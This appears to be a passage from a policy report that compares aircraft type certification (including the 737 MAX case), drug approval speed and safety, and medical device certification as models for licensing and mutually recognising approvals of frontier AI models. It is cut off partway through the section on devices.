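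The manufacturer first discusses its design with the FAA and applies for approval. The two then settle the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most of these come from federal rules and are very specific. For example, once a twin-engined airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at least 1.2 metres for every 100 metres it moves forward. Its emergency lights must stay bright enough for ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a flight attendant must be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. When a design has a feature the rules don't cover, the FAA adds special conditions. The Airbus A380 had 32, including one for the stairs between its decks.

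The manufacturer next plans how to show that the design meets each requirement. It stress-tests parts on the ground, flies prototypes in a wide range of conditions and sends the FAA the results, with an argument that they are good enough. The FAA's own pilots fly some of the tests, and its staff repeat a sample of the others. If the design meets every requirement, the FAA issues the certificate.

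After that, the manufacturer must still supply instructions for keeping the aircraft safe, and the authorities collect reports of failures. If they find a danger, they can issue an airworthiness directive, and nobody may then fly the aircraft except as the directive allows.

The FAA delegates some of its checking to people and organisations outside the government, called designees, who can witness tests, inspect parts and decide whether a design complies. A designee may work for the manufacturer, whose engineers usually know the aircraft best. Delegating saves the FAA a lot of staff, but the person who decides whether a part complies may have an employer who badly wants it approved.

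### How much a second authority re-examines

Aviation authorities call the second country's review validation. The FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2017) sets out the rules for American and European aircraft. Each authority keeps its own requirements but gives the other's findings "the same validity" as its own. The FAA can therefore find that a Boeing aircraft meets a European rule, and EASA treats that finding as if EASA had made it. EASA also recognises the FAA's designee system, so Boeing employees may make some of the decisions it accepts.

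EASA examines some projects more closely than others. If Boeing moved a galley cupboard and the FAA classed the change as minor, EASA would accept it automatically. For some other projects, EASA says it issues its own certificate on the basis of the American one. It examines the technical details itself only for the remaining projects, which are generally newer or more complicated.

The authorities introduced these categories in 2017 to spend less effort on validation. Aviation Today (2017) reported that October that manufacturers and trade associations had been working with the authorities to cut repeated tests. To measure progress, the authorities agreed to record how many hours a complicated validation took, how long the applicant waited and how many new technical issues the second authority formally raised. None of these measures shows how many dangerous faults a validation caught or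 missed. The authorities also audit samples of each other's approvals, but they aren't supposed to use an audit to question an existing certificate unless the audit reveals an unsafe condition.

### What both authorities missed

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA for approval of the first 737 MAX on the same day in June 2012, and both approved it in March 2017. Validation therefore seems to have added little delay. The delay was longer for the next version, the 737-9, which the FAA certified in February 2018 and EASA in October.

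The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Some parts that Boeing carried over from earlier models only had to meet the standards that applied when those parts were new. One of these parts was the system that alerts pilots to faults. The latest standard would have required a modern, centralised system, but the MAX kept separate warnings for separate faults. On both flights that crashed, the pilots faced several alerts at once.

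EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains how the agency chose what to examine in the original validation. EASA concentrated on the main novelties it had heard about, new compliance problems, and differences between American and European rules. It looked closely at the engines, wing spoilers and cockpit displays. But nobody had adequately pointed out that the software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was new or critical.

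MCAS adjusted the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing needed it to comply fully with rules on how an aircraft handles near a stall, when the wings lose lift. EASA's later flight tests confirmed this, but also showed that the MAX could fly and land safely without MCAS, which turned out to be far more dangerous than the handling it was meant to correct.

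The MAX has a vane on each side of the fuselage to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that vane gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with this in time. It had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which allowed a less rigorous analysis.

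The FAA should have caught this first. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation, in which Boeing employees also represented the FAA, among the committee's five main factors. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the government over the MAX.

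EASA knew too little about MCAS, but its original validation also missed problems in two areas that it had chosen to examine. These were how pilots would handle false airspeed readings and how Boeing applied the rules on electrical wiring. After the crashes, simulator sessions showed that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do. EASA's review also found that some wires to the tail ran too close together, so that a single failure could have moved the tail without a command. Fuller disclosure would have helped with MCAS, but probably not with these two problems.

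### Two crashes and the grounding

On 28 October 2018, pilots flying a Lion Air 737 MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta noticed that the nose kept going down by itself. They switched off the automatic adjustment of the tail and landed safely. Mechanics then worked on the system that measures airspeed and altitude, and the aircraft passed their ground test. The next day it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the vane that measures the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

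On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such a failure. EASA published the same order that day, and the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Shortly after it left the ground, its left vane had indicated an angle of 74.5 degrees and its right vane 15.3.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
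| 11 March 2019 | China orders airlines to stop flying the 737-8, while the FAA issues a notice about planned changes to MCAS |
| 12 March 2019 | EASA suspends all flights by the 737-8 and 737-9 in Europe |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada and the United States ground the aircraft |
| November 2020 | The FAA allows the MAX to return |
| 27 January 2021 | EASA allows it to return, after Brazil and Canada |

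The FAA had certified the aircraft and had the most information about it, yet China and Europe grounded it first. EASA acted because evidence suggested that the two crashes had similar causes. It didn't need to finish an investigation or persuade the FAA. Foreign authorities had relied heavily on the American approval, but they had kept the right to ground the aircraft and used it within two days of the second crash. Any agreement to accept foreign approvals of frontier models should preserve that right.

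### Europe's separate conditions

EASA decided for itself, rather than relying on the FAA, when the MAX was safe again. According to Wings Magazine, it set four conditions: EASA had to understand both accidents well enough, it had to approve Boeing's changes and make them compulsory, it had to complete its own review of the wider design, and airlines had to train their pilots adequately. About 20 EASA experts worked on this for around 20 months (EASA, 2020). EASA ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions and "did not rely on others to do this" (quoted in MRO Business Today).

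Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return* explains that EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA, so European and American airlines fly the same aircraft. New software stops any unintended nose-down movement that the pilots couldn't easily correct by hand. But EASA set different rules for flying the aircraft. It allowed pilots to switch off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, if a false reading had set it off. It also banned certain high-precision landings, because Boeing hadn't suitably tested what would happen if a sensor failed during one.

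EASA found smaller problems too. For example, Boeing had calculated the lowest height for using the autopilot by assuming that pilots would notice a fault within half a second. EASA didn't think Boeing's analysis justified that assumption and required a limit based on one second.

The second review delayed the MAX's return to Europe by about ten weeks after the American decision. That is a fairly short delay given the extra restrictions it brought and the problems it uncovered. The true delay could be longer, since the FAA and EASA worked together throughout and EASA's questions may have held up the FAA as well. But the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet by then, so airlines probably lost less from the delay than they would have in a normal year.

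According to Creamer Media (2021), EASA acted as Britain's technical agent, but the British regulator could see all of EASA's technical work on the MAX, reviewed it and took part in the simulator evaluations. A country with few AI testers could similarly send two or three people to join another country's tests.

### After the MAX returned

EASA concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". Boeing agreed to improve how it analyses failures and checks its designs for the planned 737-10 and all later 737s. EASA said it would verify these improvements when it validated the 737-10. The 737-10 must also have a more reliable way of measuring the angle of the oncoming air, which Boeing must then fit to MAXs already in service.

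The later aircraft therefore has to pass checks that the original MAX should have passed. If its approval takes longer than the first MAX's did, part of the extra time goes to work that Boeing and the authorities had not done properly before. Comparing approval times alone would wrongly count all the extra time as new bureaucracy.

The two authorities continued to rely on each other after the crashes. A new version of their procedures took effect in November 2023 and an amendment to it in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. Without such an agreement, each would need enough specialists to certify the other's aircraft from the beginning.

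### A type certificate for a frontier model

*Certified Safe* adapts type certification to AI. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would regulate any American model whose training would take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as California's. Companies don't need the FAA's authorisation to build a prototype on the ground, but they would need this regulator's approval before they could begin training a model.

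| Stage | What the developer does | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Describes the model, its expected abilities and the security of its data centres | Whether training may begin |
| During training | Tests partly trained versions and plans the final tests | Which requirements the finished model has to meet |
| After training | Carries out the planned tests and argues that the model meets the requirements | Whether to allow release, and on what conditions |
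| After release | Reports incidents and repeats some tests | Whether the approval remains valid |

Approval is needed before training because a finished model can do harm before anyone releases it. For example, thieves can steal its weights, so the data centre has to be secure from the start. The level of security needed depends on what the model will be able to do, so the developer has to predict its abilities at several points during training.

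Suppose a developer predicts that its model will solve 30% to 40% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, but the model solves 60%. The developer would have to revise its later predictions and perhaps improve security. If the new predictions were alarming enough, a board of officials and independent experts could pause the training. A developer couldn't avoid this by always predicting a very capable model, because it would then have to pay for stronger security than it needed.

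The regulator writes the certification basis and the developer plans the experiments while the model is being trained. Because training a frontier model takes months, much of this paperwork needn't delay the release. The requirements should be specific enough to test, but together they should cover every serious danger. These aims conflict, since a list of precise test scores can easily leave out a danger that nobody has learned to measure. Under the proposal, regulators would start with broader principles and make them more precise as they gain experience.

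The regulator would have full access to the model, including its weights. It would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and could add its own private tests. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could either retrain it, which would mean repeating a large share of the tests, or ask for a narrower release. A model too risky for the public might, for example, get approval for use by a few hundred vetted engineers.

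A developer whose model is approved receives a deployment card, which states where and how it may release the model, and any other release is illegal. It also receives instructions for continued safety, which require it to report incidents, accept inspections and retest the model as people find better ways to use it. If it retrains the model slightly to fix a safety problem, it must notify the regulator, but customers can usually keep using the model while the developer repeats some of the tests. The EU's software certification scheme treats urgent patches in much the same way.

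### Five problems with the proposal

The proposal identifies five difficulties that would need substantial further work, one of which is secret use. After an approved training run, a company could copy the model for its own engineers to use, or show the regulator one model and release another. Unlike an aircraft, which earns nothing until it flies, an unreleased model can write software for its developer from the first day. The proposal recommends protecting employees who report such conduct and developing hardware checks that confirm which model a company trained.

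It argues that most companies would behave because they would soon need approval for their next model. Boeing needs a new type certificate much less often, which might help explain why it took the risk it did. This is a good argument about ordinary misconduct, but it is weaker if a company believes one model will put it permanently ahead of its rivals, which is also when secret use would be most dangerous.

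Writing the certification basis may be the hardest task. The regulator has to list the ways a model could cause serious harm, with little experience to draw on. It may assume that the worst future accident will resemble the worst past one. Two safeguards could also each pass their own test and then fail together. The requirements would differ for a public chatbot, a model with published weights and a model that only the developer's staff may use. Most of the tests a regulator might cite also become too easy within a few years.

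Even with a good list, the developer needs experiments that show whether the model complies. Aviation regulators can set exact limits. The FAA's rules for commercial space launches, for example, limit expected casualties from debris, toxic gas and blasts to an average of one per 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Under the proposal, regulators may be able to do without one, but they would then have to judge whether a collection of imperfect tests was convincing enough.

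A fixed threshold for regulation would also become outdated. In 2021 the best model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By late 2023 Mistral-7B outperformed it on a common test of knowledge with 7 billion. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. More companies will also be able to afford training runs above it, and the regulator could receive far more applications than its staff can handle.

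The fifth difficulty is that approval could slow American developers and help foreign competitors. Recognition abroad would reduce this problem only if other countries also regulated their own developers. Boeing's main rival, Airbus, needs approval from EASA, so the FAA doesn't put Boeing at an obvious disadvantage by requiring a type certificate. If the United States required a licence for frontier models today, China and Europe would have no equivalent requirement.

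### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

*Certified Safe* argues for copying the FAA because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. (A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.) The count of two deaths excludes the 346 people killed when 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, although the FAA had certified the MAX. The FAA's record on design approval has to include accidents abroad, especially when foreign authorities rely on its work.

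Aircraft also change slowly. The 737 first flew in 1967, and the MAX is only its fourth generation. Boeing received approval for the first MAX nearly five years after applying. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few months after GPT-5.6. Even a one-year approval process would often finish after the developer had replaced the model, unless most of the work could be done during training, as the proposal intends.

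However, slow change partly caused the MAX's problems. Because the aircraft was a derivative of earlier 737s, the authorities could concentrate on what was new, but they still overlooked a dangerous new feature. An AI developer would have a similar reason to describe a new model as a small update, and might believe it.

When an airliner crashes, independent investigators have to find out why. After the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's investigators published a preliminary report within a month and a final report with 89 findings within a year. Experts from Australia, Singapore and the United States helped read the flight recorder. AI developers have to report some serious incidents to governments, but no international rule requires an independent investigation with a public report. The developer also usually keeps the records equivalent to a flight recorder's. AI incidents can also be harder to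 detect than plane crashes, since the victims of a cyber-attack may never learn that a model was involved or which model it was.

Aviation's detailed requirements come from decades of such investigations. Regulators know how engines fail and how long passengers need to leave a dark cabin because these things have happened many times. This experience helped least with MCAS, which was new and depended on wrong assumptions about how pilots would react. Much of what regulators must judge in frontier models is new each time. They also can't wait to learn from accidents if the one they fear most is an epidemic.

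Aircraft designers mostly have to plan for bad weather, worn parts and human error. A frontier model also has users who keep trying to get past its safeguards, and one who finds a way can tell everyone else. A test of those safeguards may therefore be out of date within weeks, while a test flight in strong wind remains good evidence for years because wind conditions don't change in response to the test.

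Validation may be the easiest part of aviation's system to adapt. A second country could accept most of the first regulator's tests of a frontier model and examine a few subjects itself. The MAX case suggests that it shouldn't choose all of them from the developer's list of what is new. It could pick some at random and ask the first regulator for everything it has on them, including failed tests. This would take longer than accepting the approval, but a developer couldn't keep a function away from the second regulator just by calling it routine.

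## Medicines: what faster and slower approval did to safety

Regulators have checked medicines before sale for almost ninety years, and they have changed the speed of their reviews often enough for researchers to compare the results. A slower review can keep a dangerous drug away from patients, but it also delays useful drugs, and few statistics include the patients who die waiting for one. The United States has the best-studied record. Researchers disagree about whether slower reviews prevented more harm than they caused, and the answer depends heavily on what the regulator did with the extra time.

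### The drugs behind the American laws

In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a liquid related to antifreeze. The company didn't check whether the mixture was poisonous, because no law required it to, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The manufacturer could start selling the drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

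In September 1960, an American firm applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, which companies in Europe had sold as a sedative since 1957. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, thought the firm hadn't tested the drug enough and kept asking for more data, which restarted the review period each time. In late 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe deformities in babies. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

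The United States largely escaped the harm thalidomide caused, but Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that 1,200 American doctors had received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten babies had deformities as a result.

Kelsey's delay protected Americans mainly because evidence of harm arrived in the meantime from countries that already allowed thalidomide. If the FDA had relied on the drug's acceptance in Europe, it would have repeated Europe's mistake. This is an advantage of separate national decisions, although in this case it depended on children in other countries being harmed.

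A 1962 law required the FDA to find a drug effective as well as safe, and let it supervise tests on people. It also removed the FDA's time limit, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. The effectiveness rule wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but supervision could have prevented the casual "experiments".

The paperwork grew much longer. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted a 27-page report for one drug in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine filled 167 volumes.

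### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted how many drugs with a new active ingredient reached the American market. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 to test whether the number of new drugs would have fallen without the law. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs companies had already developed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the law, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

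Fifteen years of data are weak support for such a precise conclusion, especially since the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is more convincing. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The law probably caused much of the decline, though perhaps not all.

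The decline would have been welcome if the missing drugs didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. Sales barely changed. Drugs introduced in 1960–62 averaged 8.3% of the prescriptions in their categories after one year and after four years. He concluded that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs and had lost much more by not having the missing drugs. He put the net loss at 5–10% of what Americans spent on drugs.

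This argument depends on doctors being able to tell within four years whether a drug works. Seidman points out that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments and rely heavily on information from the manufacturer. A useless cold drug can seem to work for decades because colds go away by themselves.

The FDA's review of older drugs supports Seidman. The 1962 law also required the FDA to check whether drugs approved since 1938 were effective. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although many doctors had kept prescribing them. Some of the ineffective products were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman left out of most of his calculations, but the total is still hard to reconcile with his conclusion that there was almost no waste.

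Peltzman also says the paper doesn't examine the law's effect on safety. The paper is good evidence that strict approval can reduce the number of new products, but it can't show whether the law prevented another thalidomide.

### Companies pay for faster reviews

By the late 1980s, drug companies and people with AIDS were demanding faster decisions on new drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA a fee, now over $4 million for most new drugs, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, it promises to decide on 90% of applications by a target date. The targets are now ten months for an ordinary drug and six for one that would be a major improvement. The FDA can still reject a drug, and no law punishes it for missing a target.

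The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Two studies published in 2008 reached different conclusions about the change.

### Life-years gained and lost

In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), the working paper behind one of the 2008 studies, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that patients and companies gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years because drugs reached the market sooner. They estimated that drugs which companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. On these figures, the gain from faster review was at least three times the loss.

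The study estimated the gain in money and converted it to life-years at $100,000 each, so the life-year total includes the companies' extra profits. It didn't observe patients living longer. In the 2008 version, total gains ranged from $14 billion to $31 billion, of which $7 billion to $11 billion went to companies. The patients' share is closer to a health benefit, but it also depends on what people and insurers were willing to pay for drugs.

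Philipson and colleagues meant their estimate of the loss to be generous to critics, so they assumed that the user-fee law caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Philipson and Sun later estimated that reduced safety cost no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

This supposed maximum was too low, mainly because of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted victims using side-effect reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, and estimated 1,349 deaths. Such reports miss most cases because most people who have a heart attack never suspect their painkiller.

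In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues instead compared heart attacks among Vioxx users with those among people who took similar drugs. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious cases of heart disease in the United States. If 44% were fatal, as they assumed, at least 38,720 people died. If each death took 16.2 years of life, the average Philipson and colleagues used, about 627,000 life-years were lost to Vioxx alone, twice the highest estimate of the life-years gained from faster review. One FDA official dismissed the number of deaths as the product of a mathematical model, but even a quarter as many deaths would far exceed the original maximum estimate of harm.

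Faster review may still have done more good than harm, because Vioxx might have reached patients anyway. It was on sale for 64 months. Suppose that without the user-fee law it would have gone on sale ten months later and left the market on the same date. If people used it evenly over the 64 months, the law would be responsible for 10/64 of the loss, or about 98,000 life-years. That is more than the 56,000 that Philipson and colleagues allowed for all drugs, but less than the estimated gain. If a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx altogether, the law would be responsible for all 627,000.

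An extra year before approving Vioxx might have helped the FDA decide, but waiting for evidence protects patients only if the regulator acts on it. Merck was already running a trial with about 8,000 patients when the FDA approved the drug in May 1999. By 2000, the trial showed several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller. After receiving this result, the FDA left Vioxx on the market and took two years to add a warning to the label.

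### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In the other 2008 study, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs it approved at other times, and checked which later had safety problems.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
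| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

For example, if companies withdrew 2 of every 100 other drugs, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10 of every 100 drugs approved just before a deadline. The intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare, so the true effect could be small or very large.

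The study shows that drugs approved close to a deadline had problems more often, but the deadline may not be the reason. Reviewers might take longest over the drugs that worry them most, so riskier drugs could end up being approved near the deadline. However, the comparison group also included drugs that missed their deadlines, which should have been at least as worrying, so hasty decisions are a plausible explanation. The study doesn't count the people who benefited from getting a drug earlier, so it can't show whether the deadlines did more harm than good.

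FDA officials challenged the result in the same journal within months. In a larger study, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this too in *Time Enough for Safety*.

Researchers outside both groups have since found a similar pattern. Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public alert. Only three of the 123 problems led to withdrawals. Drugs approved close to the deadline had significantly more problems.

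Yet drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*. Presumably the evidence for some drugs is so clear that reviewers can finish quickly. So a short review isn't necessarily a bad one, though a review rushed at the end may be.

### The December rush

Regulators may rush even when nobody sets a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected drug approvals from the United States, the EU and some of its members, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than double the average for other months. None of these regulators seems to have an official year-end quota, but Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending applications before the new year.

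Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and the EU. In the United States, approvals also rose before Thanksgiving, and those drugs had more reported side effects too. Neither happened in the EU, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Companies don't seem to cause the December pattern by timing their applications, because drugs due for a decision in December were no riskier than others.

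Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimated the harm. The American and EU regulators approve about 77 drugs each December. If each has 20% more than the usual 1,200 reports, that makes about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of these concern deaths, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000.

These numbers are uncertain because they depend on the same kind of side-effect reports that misled Philipson and colleagues about Vioxx, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem. With all controls included, the American result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though the European result easily meets it. The evidence for the rush is much stronger than the evidence for the number of deaths.

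### Evidence time and queue time

Splitting the delay into evidence time and queue time makes the studies easier to reconcile. During evidence time, somebody is learning about the product, for example by running a trial, checking the data or inspecting a factory. During queue time, the application is waiting for someone to pick it up.

Suppose a review takes 20 months. The application waits eight months for a reviewer, experts study it for six, and the company spends another six on a further trial the experts requested. Hiring more reviewers could remove most of the first eight months without reducing safety. A ten-month deadline would also encourage the FDA to start sooner, but if it still started late, the experts would have to hurry or skip the extra trial. The 1992 law both paid for reviewers and set deadlines, so it could spare patients needless waiting and also make some decisions worse.

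Time spent in a queue can occasionally help by chance, when evidence arrives from another country or from a trial already under way. But this would be a strange reason to keep a queue, because a regulator that expects important results in six months can delay its decision until they arrive.

More time with the same documents may not help much either. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for warning signs in the FDA's review data. Drugs that already had a boxed warning or a priority review were more likely to have serious problems later, but most other easily measured factors didn't predict them. The FDA employed several of the researchers, so they had some interest in finding that the agency couldn't have known. Still, arithmetic supports their finding. If a side effect occurs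 in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If no case occurs in the trial, another year spent reading the results won't reveal the side effect.

A regulator can also shorten the time needed to gather evidence. Since 2012 the FDA has given companies intensive advice on trials of drugs that show unusual early promise, which it calls breakthrough therapies. Chandra and colleagues found that the programme shortened late trials by nearly a quarter without a detectable loss of safety. Their study appeared in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* and is discussed in ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025). It could also have missed rare side effects, but better-planned trials look like a safer way to save time than a rushed decision at the end.

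Governments that review frontier AI models could, from the start, record the time a model waits for testing separately from the time testing takes. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March and the testers begin on 20 March because they are busy with another one, those 19 days are queue time. This wait doesn't benefit the public, and hiring more testers would shorten it.

### What regulators accept from one another

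Drug companies don't usually have to repeat their trials in every country. The United States, the EU and Japan agreed on a common format for applications about 25 years ago, and their regulators often accept trials from abroad. Each regulator still reviews the results itself. The formal review targets for an ordinary drug are 300 days in the United States, 210 in the EU and 360 in Japan, according to Cohen and colleagues. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the EU doesn't count the time the company takes to answer questions.

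Medicines regulators have several ways to avoid repeating each other's work.

| Arrangement | What the regulator accepts | Time allowed | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US agreement on factories | The other side's inspection report | No approval deadline | Yes, it can inspect the factory itself |
| EU central approval | One decision for the whole EU | 210 days of assessment, plus pauses and the final decision | A country can argue and vote, but can't opt out |
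| EU mutual recognition | Another member state's approval | 90 days, longer in a dispute | Only for a potential serious risk to public health |
| UK international recognition | An approval by one of several trusted regulators | 60 days, or 110 for harder cases | Yes |

Factory inspections are the simplest case, because inspectors in Europe and the United States check for much the same things, such as clean equipment and accurate records. Even so, a working agreement took two decades. The 1998 EU–US agreement covered medicine factories, but that part, like the part on electrical safety, never really worked. The two sides revised it in 2017 and then assessed each other's inspectors country by country. In July 2019 the FDA recognised the last of the EU's national inspectorates.

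The agreement can improve safety as well as save money. An FDA inspector who doesn't have to visit a well-run factory in Denmark has time for one in India that nobody has visited for years. The regulators haven't published a comparison showing whether medicines became safer as a result.

### One decision for Europe, or one after another

The EU uses central approval for most new drugs, and requires it for new treatments for cancer, diabetes and several other diseases. Experts from two member states lead the European Medicines Agency's assessment, and a committee with members from every member state votes on it. The European Commission then makes one decision that applies throughout the EU. This is closer to a single regulator than to mutual recognition.

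Mutual recognition is for other medicines, including many copies of older drugs. A company first gets approval in one country, say Portugal, and then asks others to accept it. Those countries have 90 days to study the Portuguese report. Austria, for example, can object if it sees a potential serious risk to public health, but not merely because it would have preferred a larger trial. If it objects, the countries have another 60 days to settle the matter among themselves, and if they fail, the European Medicines Agency's experts examine it.

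The ground for refusal is narrow because national authorities routinely objected under an earlier European procedure, which only required them to take another country's approval into account. An agreement on frontier AI that let each government reject foreign approvals for any reason would probably have the same problem.

Recognition can also spread mistakes, as it did with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Vioxx reached many European countries through mutual recognition, so their patients took the same risk as Americans. It would be unfair to blame the procedure, since the FDA separately reviewed much the same trials and approved the drug too.

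### Britain's reliance on foreign approvals

Britain left the EU's system and now has to license medicines itself, with a much smaller market to pay for the work. Since January 2024 its regulator, the MHRA, has had an international recognition procedure, which lets a company apply with an approval from Australia, Canada, the EU or one of its members, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States.

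The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days if the foreign approval is less than two years old and the case is straightforward. It allows 110 days for approvals up to ten years old and for more difficult products, such as gene therapies. The company must provide the foreign regulator's full assessment, so British reviewers can see the reasons for the approval and any doubts about it, and they can still refuse. This reliance is unilateral, because none of the other regulators has promised to accept British approvals in return.

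The 60 days begin only after the foreign regulator has finished its review and the company has applied in Britain. If the FDA approves a drug on 1 March and the company applies in Britain on 1 May, British patients can expect a decision around 30 June, four months after the American one. Meeting the time limit also requires enough reviewers. By 2023 a staff shortage had left the MHRA with a large backlog of applications, which can delay even short assessments.

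It is too early to know whether medicines approved through the British procedure are as safe as others. The procedure is less than three years old, and in the study by Downing and colleagues, the first safety problem typically emerged about four years after approval. If the December rush does make approvals worse, Britain may repeat some of the errors. The MHRA could reduce this risk with little extra work by looking more closely at foreign approvals from the last weeks of the year.

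Regulators can also review a drug together. Since 2019 the FDA has invited authorities in countries such as Australia, Canada and Britain to examine some cancer drugs at the same time as its own staff. They discuss the evidence during the review, but each makes its own decision. This costs more than accepting a finished approval, because every country needs qualified reviewers. But patients in the smaller countries don't have to wait for the FDA to finish, and an Australian reviewer can raise a doubt before any country has approved the drug. Joint review would suit frontier models, since developers usually want to release them in many countries on the same day.

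## Medical devices: private certifiers and the single audit

Public authorities decide whether a new medicine can go on sale. In Europe, however, notified bodies, most of them private companies, make that decision for high-risk medical devices such as heart valves and artificial hips. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. In the United States, the FDA decides on both drugs and devices. Many devices have gone through both systems, so researchers can compare the results.

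### One heart valve, two routes

Suppose a company in Galway finished a new kind of artificial heart valve in 2008. To sell it in Europe, the company could go to any notified body qualified to assess such devices. The notified body would inspect the company's quality system, read the design documents and come back for regular checks. To sell it in the United States, the company needed the FDA's premarket approval.

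| | European certificate, before the 2017 reform | FDA premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A notified body that the company chooses and pays | The FDA |
| What the company has to show | That the valve works as intended and is probably safe | That the valve is reasonably safe and effective, normally in clinical trials |
| If the answer is no | The company can try another notified body | The company can't apply elsewhere |
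| What doctors can read about the decision | Very little | A summary of the evidence |

The FDA charges companies a fee too, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't pay another American agency to review the device instead. Less novel devices can use an easier American route, called 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is much like one already on sale.

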